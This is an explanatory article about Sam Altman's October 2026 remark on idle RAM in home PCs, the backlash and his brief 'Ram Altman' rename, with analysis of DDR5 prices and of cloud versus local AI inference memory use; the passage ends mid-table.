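# Sam Altman's November 2026 reply to the backlash over his PC memory remarks, and his "Ram Altman" rename

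## What did Altman say about memory in home computers, and why did it anger people?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. On 29 October 2026 he told a podcast host that it was "quite terrible", from a global point of view, for so much of the world's scarce computer memory to sit mostly idle in people's own machines. Memory cost several times what it had a year earlier, largely because of demand from AI data centres, and OpenAI was itself one of the largest customers. Hardware journalists, PC owners and Elon Musk mocked him for days. On the night of 3 to 4 November Altman replied on X, where he briefly changed his display name to "Ram Altman", complained that people had taken him out of context and called for more memory production. He returned to the subject in a mid-November interview with the news outlet Semafor.

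### Memory chips, and where AI models run

Random-access memory (RAM) holds the programs and data a computer is using. It is far faster than a disk but loses its contents when the power goes off. A PC with too little RAM has to keep moving data to and from the disk, which slows it down badly.

Nearly all RAM is made of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips, which store each bit as a tiny electric charge. These chips are called "dynamic" because the charge leaks away within a fraction of a second and must be constantly refreshed. Desktop PCs and many servers use a standard form of DRAM called DDR5. Shops sell it in kits, usually a pair of small circuit boards that plug into the computer's main board.

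The processors that run large AI models mostly use another form, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of DRAM chips beside the processor, with a thousand or more connections to it, so it delivers data much faster than DDR5. It also takes more silicon per gigabyte. Manufacturers make both on silicon discs called wafers, and a wafer used for HBM cannot also be used for DDR5. Orders from data centres can therefore raise the price of DDR5 for gaming PCs, even though HBM does not fit into those PCs.

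Running a trained AI model to get answers from it is called inference. It takes a lot of memory because the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, have to be in memory. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 15 gigabytes (GB), nearly half the RAM of a well-equipped home PC. Local inference runs the model on the user's machine, so it works without an internet connection and keeps the questions private. Cloud inference sends the questions to a data centre, where one copy of the model can serve many people. Local inference is only possible with models that their developers let anyone download, and these have improved quickly.

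### The remark

Altman made his remark on *Cheeky Pint*, a podcast in which John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, talks to guests over beer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM* (2026) places the remark about 29 minutes in, when the two were discussing the idea that people will run open models on computers they already own or want to build. Data centres would matter less if that happened, but Altman did not think it would.

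Altman said that "from a global allocation perspective" it was "quite terrible" for everybody to have some of the world's limited DRAM "sitting in their own computer", as quoted in TechRadar's *'He can pry it from my cold, dead hands'* (2026). He added that this memory was "used 5% of the time", and that with supply so tight one would want the highest possible utilisation (the share of time memory is in use) in the cloud. 新智元's *奥特曼，改名“内存曼”* (2026), a long account of the affair by a Chinese technology outlet, gives these later remarks in Chinese translation. Altman was claiming that while memory is scarce, a chip does more good in a shared data centre, where it is nearly always busy, than in a home computer, where it is mostly idle.

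The 5% was Altman's own estimate, and 新智元 points out that he gave no source for it. He made the remark after a longer complaint that memory manufacturers were too cautious about building factories. The headlines mostly left out that complaint.

The phrase "global allocation" probably angered people as much as "quite terrible" did. It implies that all the memory in the world is one pool, to be distributed according to where each chip would do the most work. Someone who has paid for a PC has no particular reason to see it that way, because they own the memory and bought it for the hours when they need it.

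### What memory cost that week

Tom's Hardware's *32GB of DDR5 now costs $375 minimum* calls a 32 GB kit the "sweet spot" for gaming PCs, so its price is the one most PC builders know. 新智元 reports that the price of such a kit rose from just over $70 to nearly $450 in the year to the end of October 2026, which would be a more than sixfold increase.

Warwick (2026), in *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $450*, supports the later figure, putting the price at $449.97 on 14 October. That looks like the low end of the market, since kits from better-known brands cost more. A Corsair kit of the same size and speed averaged $579.55 over the month, according to *CORSAIR Vengeance RGB DDR5 32GB 6000MHz CL38 Price History* on MemRadar, a site that logs Amazon's prices.

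The $70 figure is harder to accept as an autumn 2025 price. Overclock3D's *DDR5 nightmare* (2025) recorded a 32 GB Crucial kit at £79 in Britain on 18 September 2025, or roughly $90 without value-added tax. The same kit cost £129 by mid-November and £314 two days before Christmas. A PC builder quoted in Tom's Hardware's *bewildered enthusiasts decry memory price increases of 100 percent or more*, written as the surge took hold, remembered 32 GB kits costing about $100 or less a month before. A figure close to 新智元's appears in an August 2026 Tom's Hardware comparison, excerpted in Slashdot's *Memory Prices Climb 500% In 12 Months* (2026). A kit then selling for $392 had cost $72 the previous summer. 新智元 seems to have compared a summer 2025 price with an October 2026 one. Measured from $90 to $100 instead, the cheapest 32 GB kits had become four and a half to five times as expensive.

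Following one product over time avoids comparing different kits. The table uses two MemRadar pages, *Kingston FURY Beast RGB 32GB DDR5 6000MHz* and *Crucial 64GB DDR5 5600MHz Price Tracker*. Each September figure is a single day's reading.

| Kit | September 2025 | October 2025 (average) | October 2026 (average) | Rise, October to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingston, 32 GB DDR5-6000 | $146.99 | $175.26 | $631.09 (to 10 October) | 260% |
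| Crucial, 64 GB DDR5-5600 | $186.99 | $269.50 | $1,167.21 (to 27 October) | 333% |

The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting month, because prices were already climbing in October 2025. Measured from September, the Crucial kit had gone up more than sixfold. It stood at $1,245 on 27 October 2026, two days before the podcast, and had set its record of $1,299 the week before. Crucial's price was ordinary for the time, as MemRadar listed four comparable 64 GB kits from another maker, G.Skill, at between $1,099.99 and $1,279.99. The comparison matters because Crucial is the consumer brand of Micron, one of the three big memory manufacturers, and Micron's announced exit from the consumer business could have made the kit unusually scarce.

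MemRadar's monthly index gives a broader measure by comparing the same listings a year apart. The median rise across 61 DDR5 kits from October 2025 to October 2026 was 323%, according to Malcolm's *MemRadar*, a notice on the product-listing site Product Hunt. So a typical kit cost a little over four times as much as it had a year before Altman spoke.

Using an older computer only partly avoided the price increases. According to figures that Slashdot excerpts, prices for kits of DDR4, the previous standard, had risen by 120% to nearly 180% by August, as builders priced out of DDR5 turned to older machines. The shortage also affected people who don't build or upgrade their own computers. The research firm Gartner expected the average PC to cost 17% more in 2026 and memory's share of the cost of materials to rise from 16% to 23%, 新智元 reports.

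Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $200 billion, while shipments grew by about 4%, according to estimates by the research firm Counterpoint reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026). These figures imply an average price about four and a half times that of a year earlier, close to what the retail listings show. Counterpoint attributed the surge to AI data centres.

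OpenAI's own demand for memory made Altman an awkward person to raise the subject. In October 2025 he had signed letters of intent in Seoul with Samsung and SK Hynix, the two South Korean firms that together hold about 70% of the DRAM market. The letters covered memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, with projected demand of up to 900,000 wafers a month. Industry estimates put that at about 40% of the world's DRAM output, 新智元 reports. A letter of intent is not a purchase, and the figure is a ceiling, so it does not show that OpenAI was taking 40% of the world's memory in October 2026, but many PC owners had that number in mind. 新智元 compared Altman to a player who also wants to referee, because one of the world's largest buyers of memory was explaining why memory belongs in data centres, and OpenAI's main business is running closed models in data centres.

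### The reaction, 30 October to 3 November

The hardware and gaming press picked up the remark the next day. At Tom's Hardware, Andrew Freedman wrote that Altman had data centres full of memory, yet the 32 GB in the reader's desktop was seemingly the problem. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says its “terrible to have everybody have a…”*, an article for the gaming site FRVR, White (2026) pointed out that the remark came in a year when many people could no longer afford PCs, consoles or phones. White also wrote that Altman objected to ordinary people having "any DRAM at all", which is more than he had said.

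By 31 October the story had reached general technology sites. Engadget covered it in *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM* (Moon, 2026). TechRadar borrowed the American gun-owners' slogan about cold, dead hands for its headline and reported that consumers online had reacted badly to the comments. The article mentioned Altman's larger point, that individual PCs rarely make full use of their memory. Its headline nearly reversed that point by describing him as unhappy that "you're using RAM in your PC", when his complaint was that people hardly used it.

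Users on X joked that Altman wanted to collect their RAM. 新智元 gathered several examples. Someone mocked up a "Sam Altman Foundation" where the public could donate memory sticks, and someone else labelled sweets as RAM over Halloween weekend. Other users replied to everything Altman wrote by asking why he wanted their RAM. In China, headline writers named him 内存曼, "Memory-man", by replacing part of the usual Chinese spelling of "Altman" with the word for memory.

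Then Musk, who helped found OpenAI, fell out with Altman and now competes with him, joined in. He wrote "The people deserve to have their RAM too!", according to Moore (2026), whose TechRadar article uses the sentence as its title. The article appeared around midday UTC on 3 November, so Musk had posted by then. Moore's summary line was "For once, Musk is right". The wording of the post differs slightly between outlets. The version in 新智元 translates back into English as "the people should also have their own RAM", a difference that could easily come from the translation. Musk's post did not name Altman, though nobody seems to have doubted whom he meant, and he added under another user's attack on Altman that he was serious.

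Musk was not neutral, because his own AI business develops the Grok models, which also need memory in data centres. That hardly mattered to PC owners, since his one-line comment made the same point they had been making since Friday.

Users soon repeated the joke under Altman's posts on subjects unrelated to hardware. When he posted that humans must always stay in control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and must not hand it the future, many replied by asking whether, if humans were to control the future, they could first have their RAM back.

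## What happened on X when he became "Ram Altman"?

Altman responded to the mockery around midnight, New York time, on the night of the US midterm elections. Over about eight minutes, he laughed at a joke, agreed to change his name and explained why. Press reports combined some of these posts or left some out, but the posts' ID numbers show their order.

### Dating the posts

Every post on X has an ID number that contains the time at which X created it. The last 22 binary digits identify the machine that issued the number and keep simultaneous posts apart. The digits before them count milliseconds from a starting point in November 2010. Dividing the ID by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the fraction leaves only that count. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 turns it into milliseconds since the start of 1970, which is how most computers keep time. For the post in which Altman agreed to the new name, the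 calculation is:

floor(2117845542021808438 / 4,194,304) = 504,933,724,885

504,933,724,885 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,793,768,699,542

The result is half a second before 05:05 UTC on 4 November 2026, or just after midnight in New York. The table gives the other posts' times, calculated the same way.

| Post | ID | UTC, 4 November | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman on control of the future | 2117794005165748448 | 01:40:12 | 8:40 p.m., 3 November |
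| A user's picture of a trap | 2117800795047592049 | 02:07:11 | 9:07 p.m., 3 November |
| Altman says it made him laugh | 2117844267020492948 | 04:59:56 | 11:59 p.m., 3 November |
| Altman agrees to the new name | 2117845542021808438 | 05:05:00 | 12:05 a.m., 4 November |
| Altman explains | 2117846298472886419 | 05:08:00 | 12:08 a.m., 4 November |

He agreed shortly after 9 p.m. on election day on the American west coast, where OpenAI is based. It was already Wednesday on the east coast, so some reports date the rename to Tuesday night and others to Wednesday.

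### From the trap to "ok yeah"

The exchange started under Altman's post on human control of superintelligence, which had nothing to do with memory. He wrote that "people should always be in control of the future" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Makes Weird Tweet After Bruising Midterm Results*, found the post hard to understand and read it as an early attempt to build a relationship with the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress that night. The timing makes that reading less certain, because Altman posted at 8:40 p.m. New York time, when results were still coming in and California's polls would stay open for more than two hours.

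It was a bad night to post about the future of AI anyway. McKay (2026) reports in *Sam Altman*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo, that voters in at least 38 jurisdictions chose that night to ban or restrict data centres.

Twenty-seven minutes after the post about control, a user replied with a picture of a trail of memory sticks leading to a trap made from a propped-up cardboard box. The caption called Sam to come closer. This description comes from the Chinese news site ifeng, whose *奥特曼回应内存分配言论争议* (2026) relays a Business Insider report. ifeng describes the post the user replied to only as being about humans keeping control of AI's future. The subject and timing both match the post that Tangermann quotes, so the two are almost certainly the same.

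Altman took nearly three hours to react. At 11:59:56 p.m. New York time, he replied that the picture had made him laugh. Another user asked whether he would change his name to "Ram Altman". Five minutes after his first reply, he answered "ok yeah", and he then made the change. The Chinese version of his answer in ifeng translates back as "sure, no problem", which sounds more enthusiastic than the original.

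Musk had no part in this exchange. Other users posted the trap picture and suggested the new name, and Moore had already reported Musk's jab more than sixteen hours before Altman wrote "ok yeah". Readers of ifeng's account could easily take the new name for a reply to Musk, because it describes his jab just before the picture and the rename.

### The explanation

Three minutes after agreeing to the name with "ok yeah", Altman continued the sentence in another post, which began "but only because…". He explained that he really did want the world to have "tons of memory", with everyone free to install as much as they liked. He added that "it is fucking annoying that this was taken out of context", and that he had long argued for the world to produce more memory.

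The post's first three words tie the complaint to the joke, but much of the coverage left them out. McKay reproduced the whole post but started his quotation at "i actually do want". The Jordanian news site خبرني did the same in Arabic in *ألتمان يغير اسم حسابه على إكس إلى Ram Altman* (2026), which also softened the swear word to "extremely annoying". Without the opening words, the post reads like a statement Altman had decided to make. In sequence it looks more like an afterthought to a joke, written within three minutes, although he may well have been waiting for an opening.

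ifeng left the explanation out altogether. Its readers learned that Altman had laughed at himself and changed his name, but not that he was annoyed or that he thought people had misrepresented him. McKay's headline could mislead in the other direction. It has Altman telling readers that they are completely right and that he is sorry for the confusion, which is a parody of the way chatbots apologise. The explanation contains no apology. Whether his complaint about context was fair depends on what he had said on the podcast, which the next section examines.

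### "I want you to have so much RAM"

TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals on controversial RAM comments* has appeared under two headlines, one quoting Altman's wish for the world to have "tons of memory" and the other quoting "I want you to have so much RAM". A reader who sees both could take the quotes for parts of one statement, but they come from separate posts.

خبرني, drawing on a report by The Verge that it got from Al Arabiya's business service, presents the two lines separately. It says Altman wrote the second in reply to a different comment and then called for building more memory.

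The reports do not give this reply's ID, so it cannot be dated to the minute like the others. It was online by 3:58 p.m. New York time on 4 November, when خبرني published its article. The article opens by reporting that Altman spent election night defending his position, so he most likely posted the reply that night. خبرني reports the reply after the explanation, which may be the order in which he posted them, but the article may have put the more important post first.

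The two posts also differ in tone. Altman complains in the explanation about how people treated his remark, but in the reply he speaks directly to one of the people teasing him and doesn't repeat the complaint.

### The jokes in India

"Ok yeah" went up at 10:35 a.m. in India, where the new name had a second meaning. Ram is the hero of the Ramayana, one of the two great Sanskrit epics, and Hindus celebrate him at Diwali, which was days away. A big-budget film of the epic was due to open on 5 November. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Becomes ‘Ram Altman’ On X* (2026) reports that Indian users joked that Altman was secretly promoting the film or had become a co-producer.

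Judging by their IDs, the four joke posts that the newspaper links to went up between about noon and 4 p.m. Indian time. The last was posted at 5:28 a.m. New York time, which suggests that the new name was still showing then, though a screenshot could have prompted the later jokes.

### Back to "Sam Altman"

Altman changed only his display name, which appears above an account's posts on X and can be edited by its owner at will. His handle, which identifies the account and forms part of its address, remained @sama.

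ifeng reports that Business Insider found the display name was "Sam Altman" again by 11 a.m. Eastern time on 4 November. Altman had agreed to the change at 12:05 a.m., so "Ram Altman" lasted less than eleven hours. It lasted more than five hours if the later Indian jokes were reactions to the live profile. Altman's reason for changing back is unknown, and OpenAI declined to comment on it.

Several articles published after 11 a.m. gave readers no sign that the new name had gone:

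- Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman renames himself 'Ram Altman' on X after facing backlash* (2026) appeared at 11:37 a.m. New York time. Its headline and summary report only the change to "Ram Altman".
- Bhardwaj (2026), in *Sam Altman becomes 'Ram Altman' on X after backlash over RAM comments*, followed at 12:04 p.m. on the Indian edition of International Business Times, again with only the new name in the headline and summary.
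- McKay reported the rename at 4:45 p.m. without its reversal.
- Mathrubhumi's *RAM പരാമർശത്തിൽ വിമർശനം നേരിട്ട് OpenAI CEO* (2026), from a newspaper in the Indian state of Kerala, came out almost fifteen hours after Business Insider's check. Its headline presents the new name as the end of the story.

The first two are easy to excuse, since headlines usually describe recent events in the present tense and the old name had not been back for long. The copy of the explanation post in McKay's article is signed "Sam Altman (@sama)", so the old name had probably returned by the time he copied it. خبرني had reported the change back about 45 minutes earlier.

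## Was he taken out of context, and what did he take back?

Altman had some reason to complain. Several headlines left out the memory shortage and, generally, that he had been talking about running AI at home. But the full remark contains the judgement that angered people, and two weeks after his posts on X he said again that part of it was true.

### The passage

The conversation is on YouTube under the title "Sam Altman's case for making compute cheap", where "compute" means the computing power that AI runs on. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) includes the podcast's own chapter list, in which the chapter on compute runs from 25:17 to 37:53. The remark, near minute 29, came about four minutes into that chapter. The episode summary on the same page covers software vulnerabilities, mathematics, robotics and several other subjects, but not memory, so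 its writer probably didn't expect this to be the part people remembered.

Altman started with memory makers. They had earned poor returns in the past and, although they were now making large profits, were still cautious about investing in new capacity. He then turned to people's hopes of running open models on their own computers, which led him to the memory in those computers.

*Sam Altman wants to take your RAM* (Holwerda, 2026), an article on the technology site OSnews, reproduces the remark from Tom's Hardware. The remark is three sentences long and has 61 words.

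His first sentence contains the phrases that angered people, "global allocation" and "quite terrible", along with the 5% estimate and the world's "limited supply". Strictly, he objected to idle memory, not all memory in homes. But he assumed home memory was idle nearly all the time, so the distinction makes little practical difference.

He then said he would prefer "maximum utilization in the cloud", but added the condition "if you're trying to deal with this very supply-constrained environment". His argument depends on that condition, because if factories could make enough memory for everyone, an idle memory stick in a bedroom wouldn't leave anyone else short.

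His last sentence was "And somehow many people's intuition is the opposite of that." He was arguing against what he saw as a common expectation that AI on home computers would relieve the pressure on data centres. He argued that it would do the reverse, because each chip that went into a home would sit idle most of the time.

### Three ways to read it

People who heard or read the remark could take Altman to be making any of these claims:

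- People should not own much RAM.
- While memory is scarce, it does more good in the cloud.
- Running AI at home is no way round the shortage.

Altman did not say that people should not own much RAM, and he did not propose to limit sales, give data centres first call on supply or take anything from anyone. He was judging how the world's memory is distributed, and a person can think a distribution wasteful without wanting to stop anyone from buying. Still, "quite terrible" is much stronger than "wasteful", and he did not acknowledge in the three sentences that someone might have a good reason to own memory that is often idle. A listener who thought he disapproved of PC owners was adding only a little to his words.

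The claim about scarcity fits Altman's words best because it accounts for "limited supply", the 5% and the "if" condition at the end. That condition is a weaker defence for Altman than it might seem, because memory was already scarce when he spoke. His argument therefore applied to every memory kit on sale that week in October 2026. The next section considers whether memory really does more good in a data centre.

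The claim about running AI at home explains why Altman mentioned home computers. EconoTimes' *Altman Calls for Fuller Cloud Memory Use as DRAM Supply Tightens* (2026) reports in its summary line that he argued local open-source AI would not eliminate the need for data centres. He made this claim as well as the one about scarcity, and used scarcity to support it. In his view, local inference cannot get round the shortage because it needs the same scarce chips and leaves them idle more of the time.

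His argument works better for new computers than for old ones. Tom's Hardware describes the hope under discussion as running AI on computers that people "may already own or want to build". Building a new PC uses memory chips that could have gone elsewhere, but the memory in an existing PC won't be moved to a data centre. Running a model on that PC would keep its memory busy more of the time, which is what Altman said he wanted.

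Yet he spoke of memory "sitting in their own computer", which sounds like memory people already have. This may be why so many of the jokes were about Altman coming to collect it. One engineer built a tool that emails Altman about the unused RAM in a person's PC, according to GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy a…"* (2026).

### What the headlines left out

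A headline has no room for 61 words, so every editor had to drop something. The table compares seven headlines from the first week.

| Article | What readers learn from the headline | Shortage mentioned? | AI at home mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes | Altman wants fuller use of cloud memory | Yes | No |
| Tom's Hardware | He thinks it terrible for a PC to have RAM | No | No |
| White, FRVR | He thinks it terrible for everybody to have some of a limited supply | Yes | No |
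| Moon, Engadget | He is upset at readers for hoarding RAM | No | No |
| TechRadar, "cold, dead hands" | He thinks it terrible that readers use RAM while data centres lack it | Yes | No |
| Holwerda, OSnews | He wants to take readers' RAM | No | No |
| Moore, TechRadar | He thinks it terrible for people to own PCs with RAM | No | No |

Three of the seven headlines mention the shortage. None mentions AI on home computers, so a reader who saw only the headlines would not have known what Altman and Collison were discussing.

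Altman can't have meant the first half of the Tom's Hardware headline literally, since a PC with no RAM does not start. The second half accurately reports his view that data centres offer better utilisation. Freedman's article supplies much of what the headline leaves out. He writes that Altman was calling local inference, and "by extension" people having DRAM at home, "quite terrible". Freedman added that extension himself, but it is sound, because Altman's argument applies to any memory that sits idle in a home, whether its owner runs AI models or plays games.

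Moon's word "hoarding" is closer to Altman's argument than it first appears, because hoarding means holding on to a scarce good without using it. The phrase "upset at you" is less accurate, because Altman complained about manufacturers' caution and where the world's memory ends up, and did not criticise anyone for buying it. Moon's summary line, directly under the headline, adds that supply is limited and that people barely use their share.

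White quoted Altman accurately and then added "instead of shoving it all in datacentres". The word "all" is White's. Altman wanted the cloud to come first during the shortage, but he did not say that homes should have no memory. Moore's headline went further, leaving out the shortage, the idleness and the global point of view, so that Altman seems to think it terrible for people to own a working PC.

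EconoTimes made the opposite mistake. Its article begins with Altman urging cloud operators to use their DRAM more intensively. "Maximum utilization in the cloud" could mean that only in isolation, because in the sentence before it Altman compares memory in the cloud with memory in people's homes. The headline does not mention home computers, so it would have given PC owners nothing to be angry about.

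Holwerda's article is the best evidence that missing context was not the whole problem, because he had read Altman's reasoning and still objected. He put the most extreme of the seven headlines directly above the full remark, including its condition. His only comment was that he was installing a 32-bit operating system without "physical address extension" on a laptop with 64 GB of RAM, "just because I can". Such a system can use at most 4 GB (2^32 bytes) of memory, which is about 6% of the laptop's total. That is close to Altman's figure for home computers, though Holwerda may not have worked that out.

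### How fair was the complaint?

A quotation is out of context when the missing words would change how a reasonable person understands it, as some of the words missing here would have.

The complaint about manufacturers makes the biggest difference. In the full passage, Altman blames the shortage on companies that are too slow to build, and mentions PC owners only afterwards. His call for more memory production also predates the night of the "Ram Altman" posts, since he had made much the same point shortly before the remark that drew the backlash.

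The condition about supply also matters, though less. It means that what sounds like a general objection to home memory applies only during a shortage. Someone can consistently think that scarce memory belongs in the cloud and want the world to make so much that people can fill their PCs with it.

Elsewhere in the episode, Altman sounds enthusiastic about what people do with computers. In the first few minutes, according to Cheeky Pint's transcript, he recalled that his first computer with an internet connection let him do things that adults "couldn't even think to ask for". He was also delighted that children of eight or ten could now make a complete video game from their own ideas. None of this requires much memory at home, since the AI that helps them can run in a data centre, but his enthusiasm makes it unlikely that he is hostile to home computers.

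His critics still have a good case when the passage is heard in full. Altman said "quite terrible" and did not retract or soften the phrase in the surrounding remarks. He also judged people's possessions by how they serve the world as a whole, and an owner who rejects that standard will reject it just as firmly after hearing the whole chapter.

In context, Altman's remarks were about local AI, which gives critics an argument that most of the headlines missed. Running an open model at home lets people use AI without paying a company like OpenAI or sending it their questions. Altman was telling people who hoped to do this that their intuition was backwards, and OpenAI gains if they believe him. He could still be right about memory, but someone who cares about independence from AI companies could find the full passage worse than the headlines.

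Altman had described this kind of distrust about twenty minutes earlier. He told Collison that his field had not "done a great job of explaining to people" why the technology's potential downsides were worth it. He then imagined someone outside the industry who expects a future with no job and no "control, or choice, or freedom". His later remark treated the memory in people's own computers as part of a global supply, to be judged by how hard it works, and such a person would likely have heard it as an example of that loss of control.

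### What he told Semafor

Altman returned to the subject in his interview with Semafor, which GamesRadar+ quoted at length on 17 November, crediting PC Gamer with spotting the quotes. He first said he wanted people to have a lot of RAM. He began to say that everybody should buy a lot of it, then corrected himself to say they should "be able to buy a lot of RAM for their own computer". The correction makes sense because 32 GB cost $450 at the time, and price was the obstacle for most people. He added that "the home tinkering is great".

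On X he had said that people took him out of context, which blames whoever quoted him. He now said instead that they had "misinterpreted" the remark, and conceded that "there is a true part of it".

The true part was the argument from the podcast. Altman said that if the shortage was going to continue, the optimal thing would be to share memory and keep it "working 100% of the time", rather than have it "sometimes off in someone's edge device", such as a laptop or phone. He had drawn the same contrast between busy shared memory and idle private memory in October, but his November wording was gentler. He said "share" instead of "the cloud", although a data centre is the obvious place to share memory in this way, and "sometimes off" instead of giving the 5% figure.

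He added two qualifications to his October remark. The first was that there were "other tradeoffs like people having their own at-home inference". In October he had mentioned local inference only to say that people's intuition about it was wrong. Now he treated it as a benefit that might justify using memory less efficiently. The second was that the optimal use of a limited supply "maybe is not the reason to make the decision". He was now distinguishing where memory would be most useful from where people should be free to put it, which the phrase "quite terrible" had not done.

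That second distinction addresses much of the anger about "global allocation", and Altman might have avoided most of the trouble if he had drawn it on the podcast. But he was tentative, saying "maybe" and introducing the idea with "whether or not we'll decide to do it", and he didn't explain who "we" were. PC owners might reasonably object that nobody had asked them to take part in such a decision.

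On the podcast, Altman and Collison had discussed a sketch about AI companies from the American comedy show *Saturday Night Live*. Altman said that humour like that "doesn't stick" unless it points out something ridiculous but true. The same test can also be applied to the RAM jokes, which had lasted for more than two weeks by the time he acknowledged the true part of his remark. He and the people making the jokes would probably disagree about which part was true.

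### Retreat or clarification?

The table tracks four claims across the three occasions. "Dropped" means Altman had made the claim before but did not repeat it, which is weaker than withdrawing it.

| Claim | Podcast, 29 October | Posts on X, 3 to 4 November | Semafor, mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle home memory is wasteful | Asserted | Dropped | Asserted again, in milder words |
| The cloud should come first | Asserted, for as long as supply is short | Dropped | Qualified: optimal, but maybe not decisive |
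| People should own plenty of RAM | Absent | Asserted | Asserted, as being able to buy it |
| Production should rise | Asserted | Asserted | Absent from the published quotations |

The last entry is the least certain, because Altman may have talked about production in a part of the interview that GamesRadar+ did not quote.

Journalists disagreed about how to describe Altman's reply. TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals and says ‘I want you to have so much RAM’* treats the posts on X as a retreat. Taken by themselves, they look like one, because Altman told people they could have as much memory as they liked and left out his reasons for thinking it better used elsewhere. GamesRadar+ likewise wrote that he had "corrected himself", although Altman complained that other people had got him wrong.

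PC Gamer's coverage of the Semafor interview supports describing Altman's reply as either a reversal or a clarification. *Sam Altman says he reckons people should have RAM, actually* (Bentley, 2026) has one headline in which he wants people to have a lot of RAM "weeks after seeming to say the opposite". In the summary beneath it, he "has since elaborated on his stance", which is closer to a clarification. "Seeming" is accurate because Altman never quite said he wanted people not to have RAM.

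Whether Altman retreated or clarified depends mostly on what a person thought he meant in October. Someone who thought he was saying that people should not own much RAM would naturally see a retreat in November. But he made the same argument about a shortage to Semafor, with the same conclusion about the optimal use of memory, so anyone who had understood him that way in October would call the rest clarification.

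"Clarification" better describes his remarks about idle memory, because he never gave up that view, but it doesn't describe what he said about running AI at home. On the podcast he presented the hope of doing so as a mistake about how to cope with scarce memory, but he told Semafor it might be a reason to accept using memory less efficiently. That was a concession to the people he had been arguing against.

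## Is memory better used in a data centre than in a home computer?

When used to run AI models, a given amount of memory usually serves more people in a data centre than in home computers, because many people can share one copy of a model. Altman instead pointed to the time that memory in home computers sits idle, which accounts for less of the saving than sharing does. Data centres also leave roughly half of their own memory empty, and they save no memory when people could run the models at home in memory they would have owned anyway.

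### What "5% of the time" could mean

Altman gave no source for his 5% figure, and he could have meant the share of the day a PC is on, the share of its memory that holds data, or the share of time it spends running AI.

His words best fit the share of time a PC is switched on. Five per cent of a day is 72 minutes. Someone who plays games for two hours every evening has the PC on for about 8% of the week, and someone who works at it for 40 hours has it on for 24%. So 5% is believable for a lightly used home computer but too low for one used for work. The phrase "sometimes off", which GamesRadar+ quotes from the Semafor interview, also suggests he was thinking of PCs that are switched off.

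Altman is very unlikely to have meant the share of memory that holds data while a PC is running. Five per cent of 32 GB is 1.6 GB, and Windows with a web browser open normally uses several times that. The joke script that emails Altman measures how much memory is unused on a running PC. According to Gasaitytė (2026), in *Ram-Altman script emails Sam Altman about unused RAM*, it checks a Linux computer's unused RAM every five minutes and can send a daily email when more than 10% is available. The script cannot run on a PC that is off, so it never reports memory that is idle because the PC is off, which is probably what Altman had in mind.

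Measuring memory use by the share of time spent on AI would suit the conversation, since Altman and Collison were discussing local models. But it would mean counting gaming, video editing and office work as idle time, which few PC owners would accept.

A fairer measure combines time and capacity. *Coach* (Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues, 2025), a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, measures memory in gigabyte-hours, so 32 GB in use for one hour is 32 gigabyte-hours. A 32 GB PC has 768 gigabyte-hours available each day. If it is on for a little over three hours with 12 GB occupied, it uses about 38, or 5%. Eight hours with 16 GB occupied uses 128, or 17%. Altman's number is therefore a reasonable guess for a casual user.

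Duncan Robertson objected on behalf of gamers in GamesRadar+'s *If Sam Altman thinks gaming PCs only use RAM 5%…* (2026). He joked that Altman would not have had much success building gaming PCs if he had used RAM in only 5% of them. A PC needs RAM whenever it is running, and a game that needs 16 GB needs it for as long as someone is playing. But an average over the whole week also includes the hours when the PC is off. Robertson thought Altman was more likely talking about inactive computers, or old ones that nobody uses any more, but still called the statement "dangerously inaccurate".

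On the podcast, Altman was talking about computers on which people hope to run AI. His remarks therefore fit inactive machines much better than old, abandoned ones, and a gaming PC is inactive for most of the week. The better objection is that gamers buy memory for their busiest hours, so their average use is a poor guide to how much they need. However, data-centre operators also buy for their busiest hours.

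### Why many people can share one model

A model's weights, which make up most of its parameters, do not change while it answers questions, so two people can use one copy at the same time. A server usually handles many conversations in a batch. It reads part of the weights from memory, applies that part to every conversation in the batch, and then moves on to the next part.

Each conversation also needs its own memory. The server stores intermediate results for all the text so far in a key-value (KV) cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. The cache grows as the conversation gets longer, and the server can reuse the space afterwards.

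A model's weights often take up much more memory than its temporary data. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *gKSM*, examined models running on Alibaba's cloud and found that KV caches and other temporary data made up less than a quarter of the memory in use. Each person who runs a model at home needs a full copy of the weights, even to ask one short question.

Suppose 1,000 people use a model with 20 GB of weights, and each active conversation takes 1 GB of memory. Each person is active 5% of the time, so an average of 50 people are active at once, with a peak of 150.

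At home: 1,000 × (20 + 1) = 21,000 GB

Shared: 20 + (150 × 1) = 170 GB

Sharing takes about 124 times less memory.

The peak of 150 allows for many people working and sleeping at the same hours. If everyone used the model at random, independent times, the number active would have a standard deviation of only about 7 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) and would almost never reach 80. *MOLT* (2026), a paper on sharing the memory of AI processors, gives the ratio of peak to average load over a week for three sets of real requests: 1.7 for an Azure conversation service, 3.0 for an Azure coding service, and 4.1 for the BurstGPT dataset. The example's ratio of three is within that range.

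Idle time explains only part of the saving. If the 1,000 people shared 150 computers, each with its own copy of the model, they would need 150 × 21 = 3,150 GB, which is 6.7 times less than 21,000 GB. Running all 150 conversations on one copy of the weights cuts the total by another factor of 18.5. Altman mentioned only idle time, which left the larger factor out of his argument.

The shared memory is not always full either. With 50 people active, the weights and conversations fill 70 of the 170 GB, or 41%. The rest is for peak demand, and an operator could keep all of it full only by making people wait at busy times.

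### When the saving shrinks

The example's assumptions favour the data centre in several ways, so the table shows the results under different ones. Where the cloud uses HBM, the shared figure is the amount of DDR5 that manufacturers could have made from the same silicon.

| Assumption | At home | Shared | Saving |
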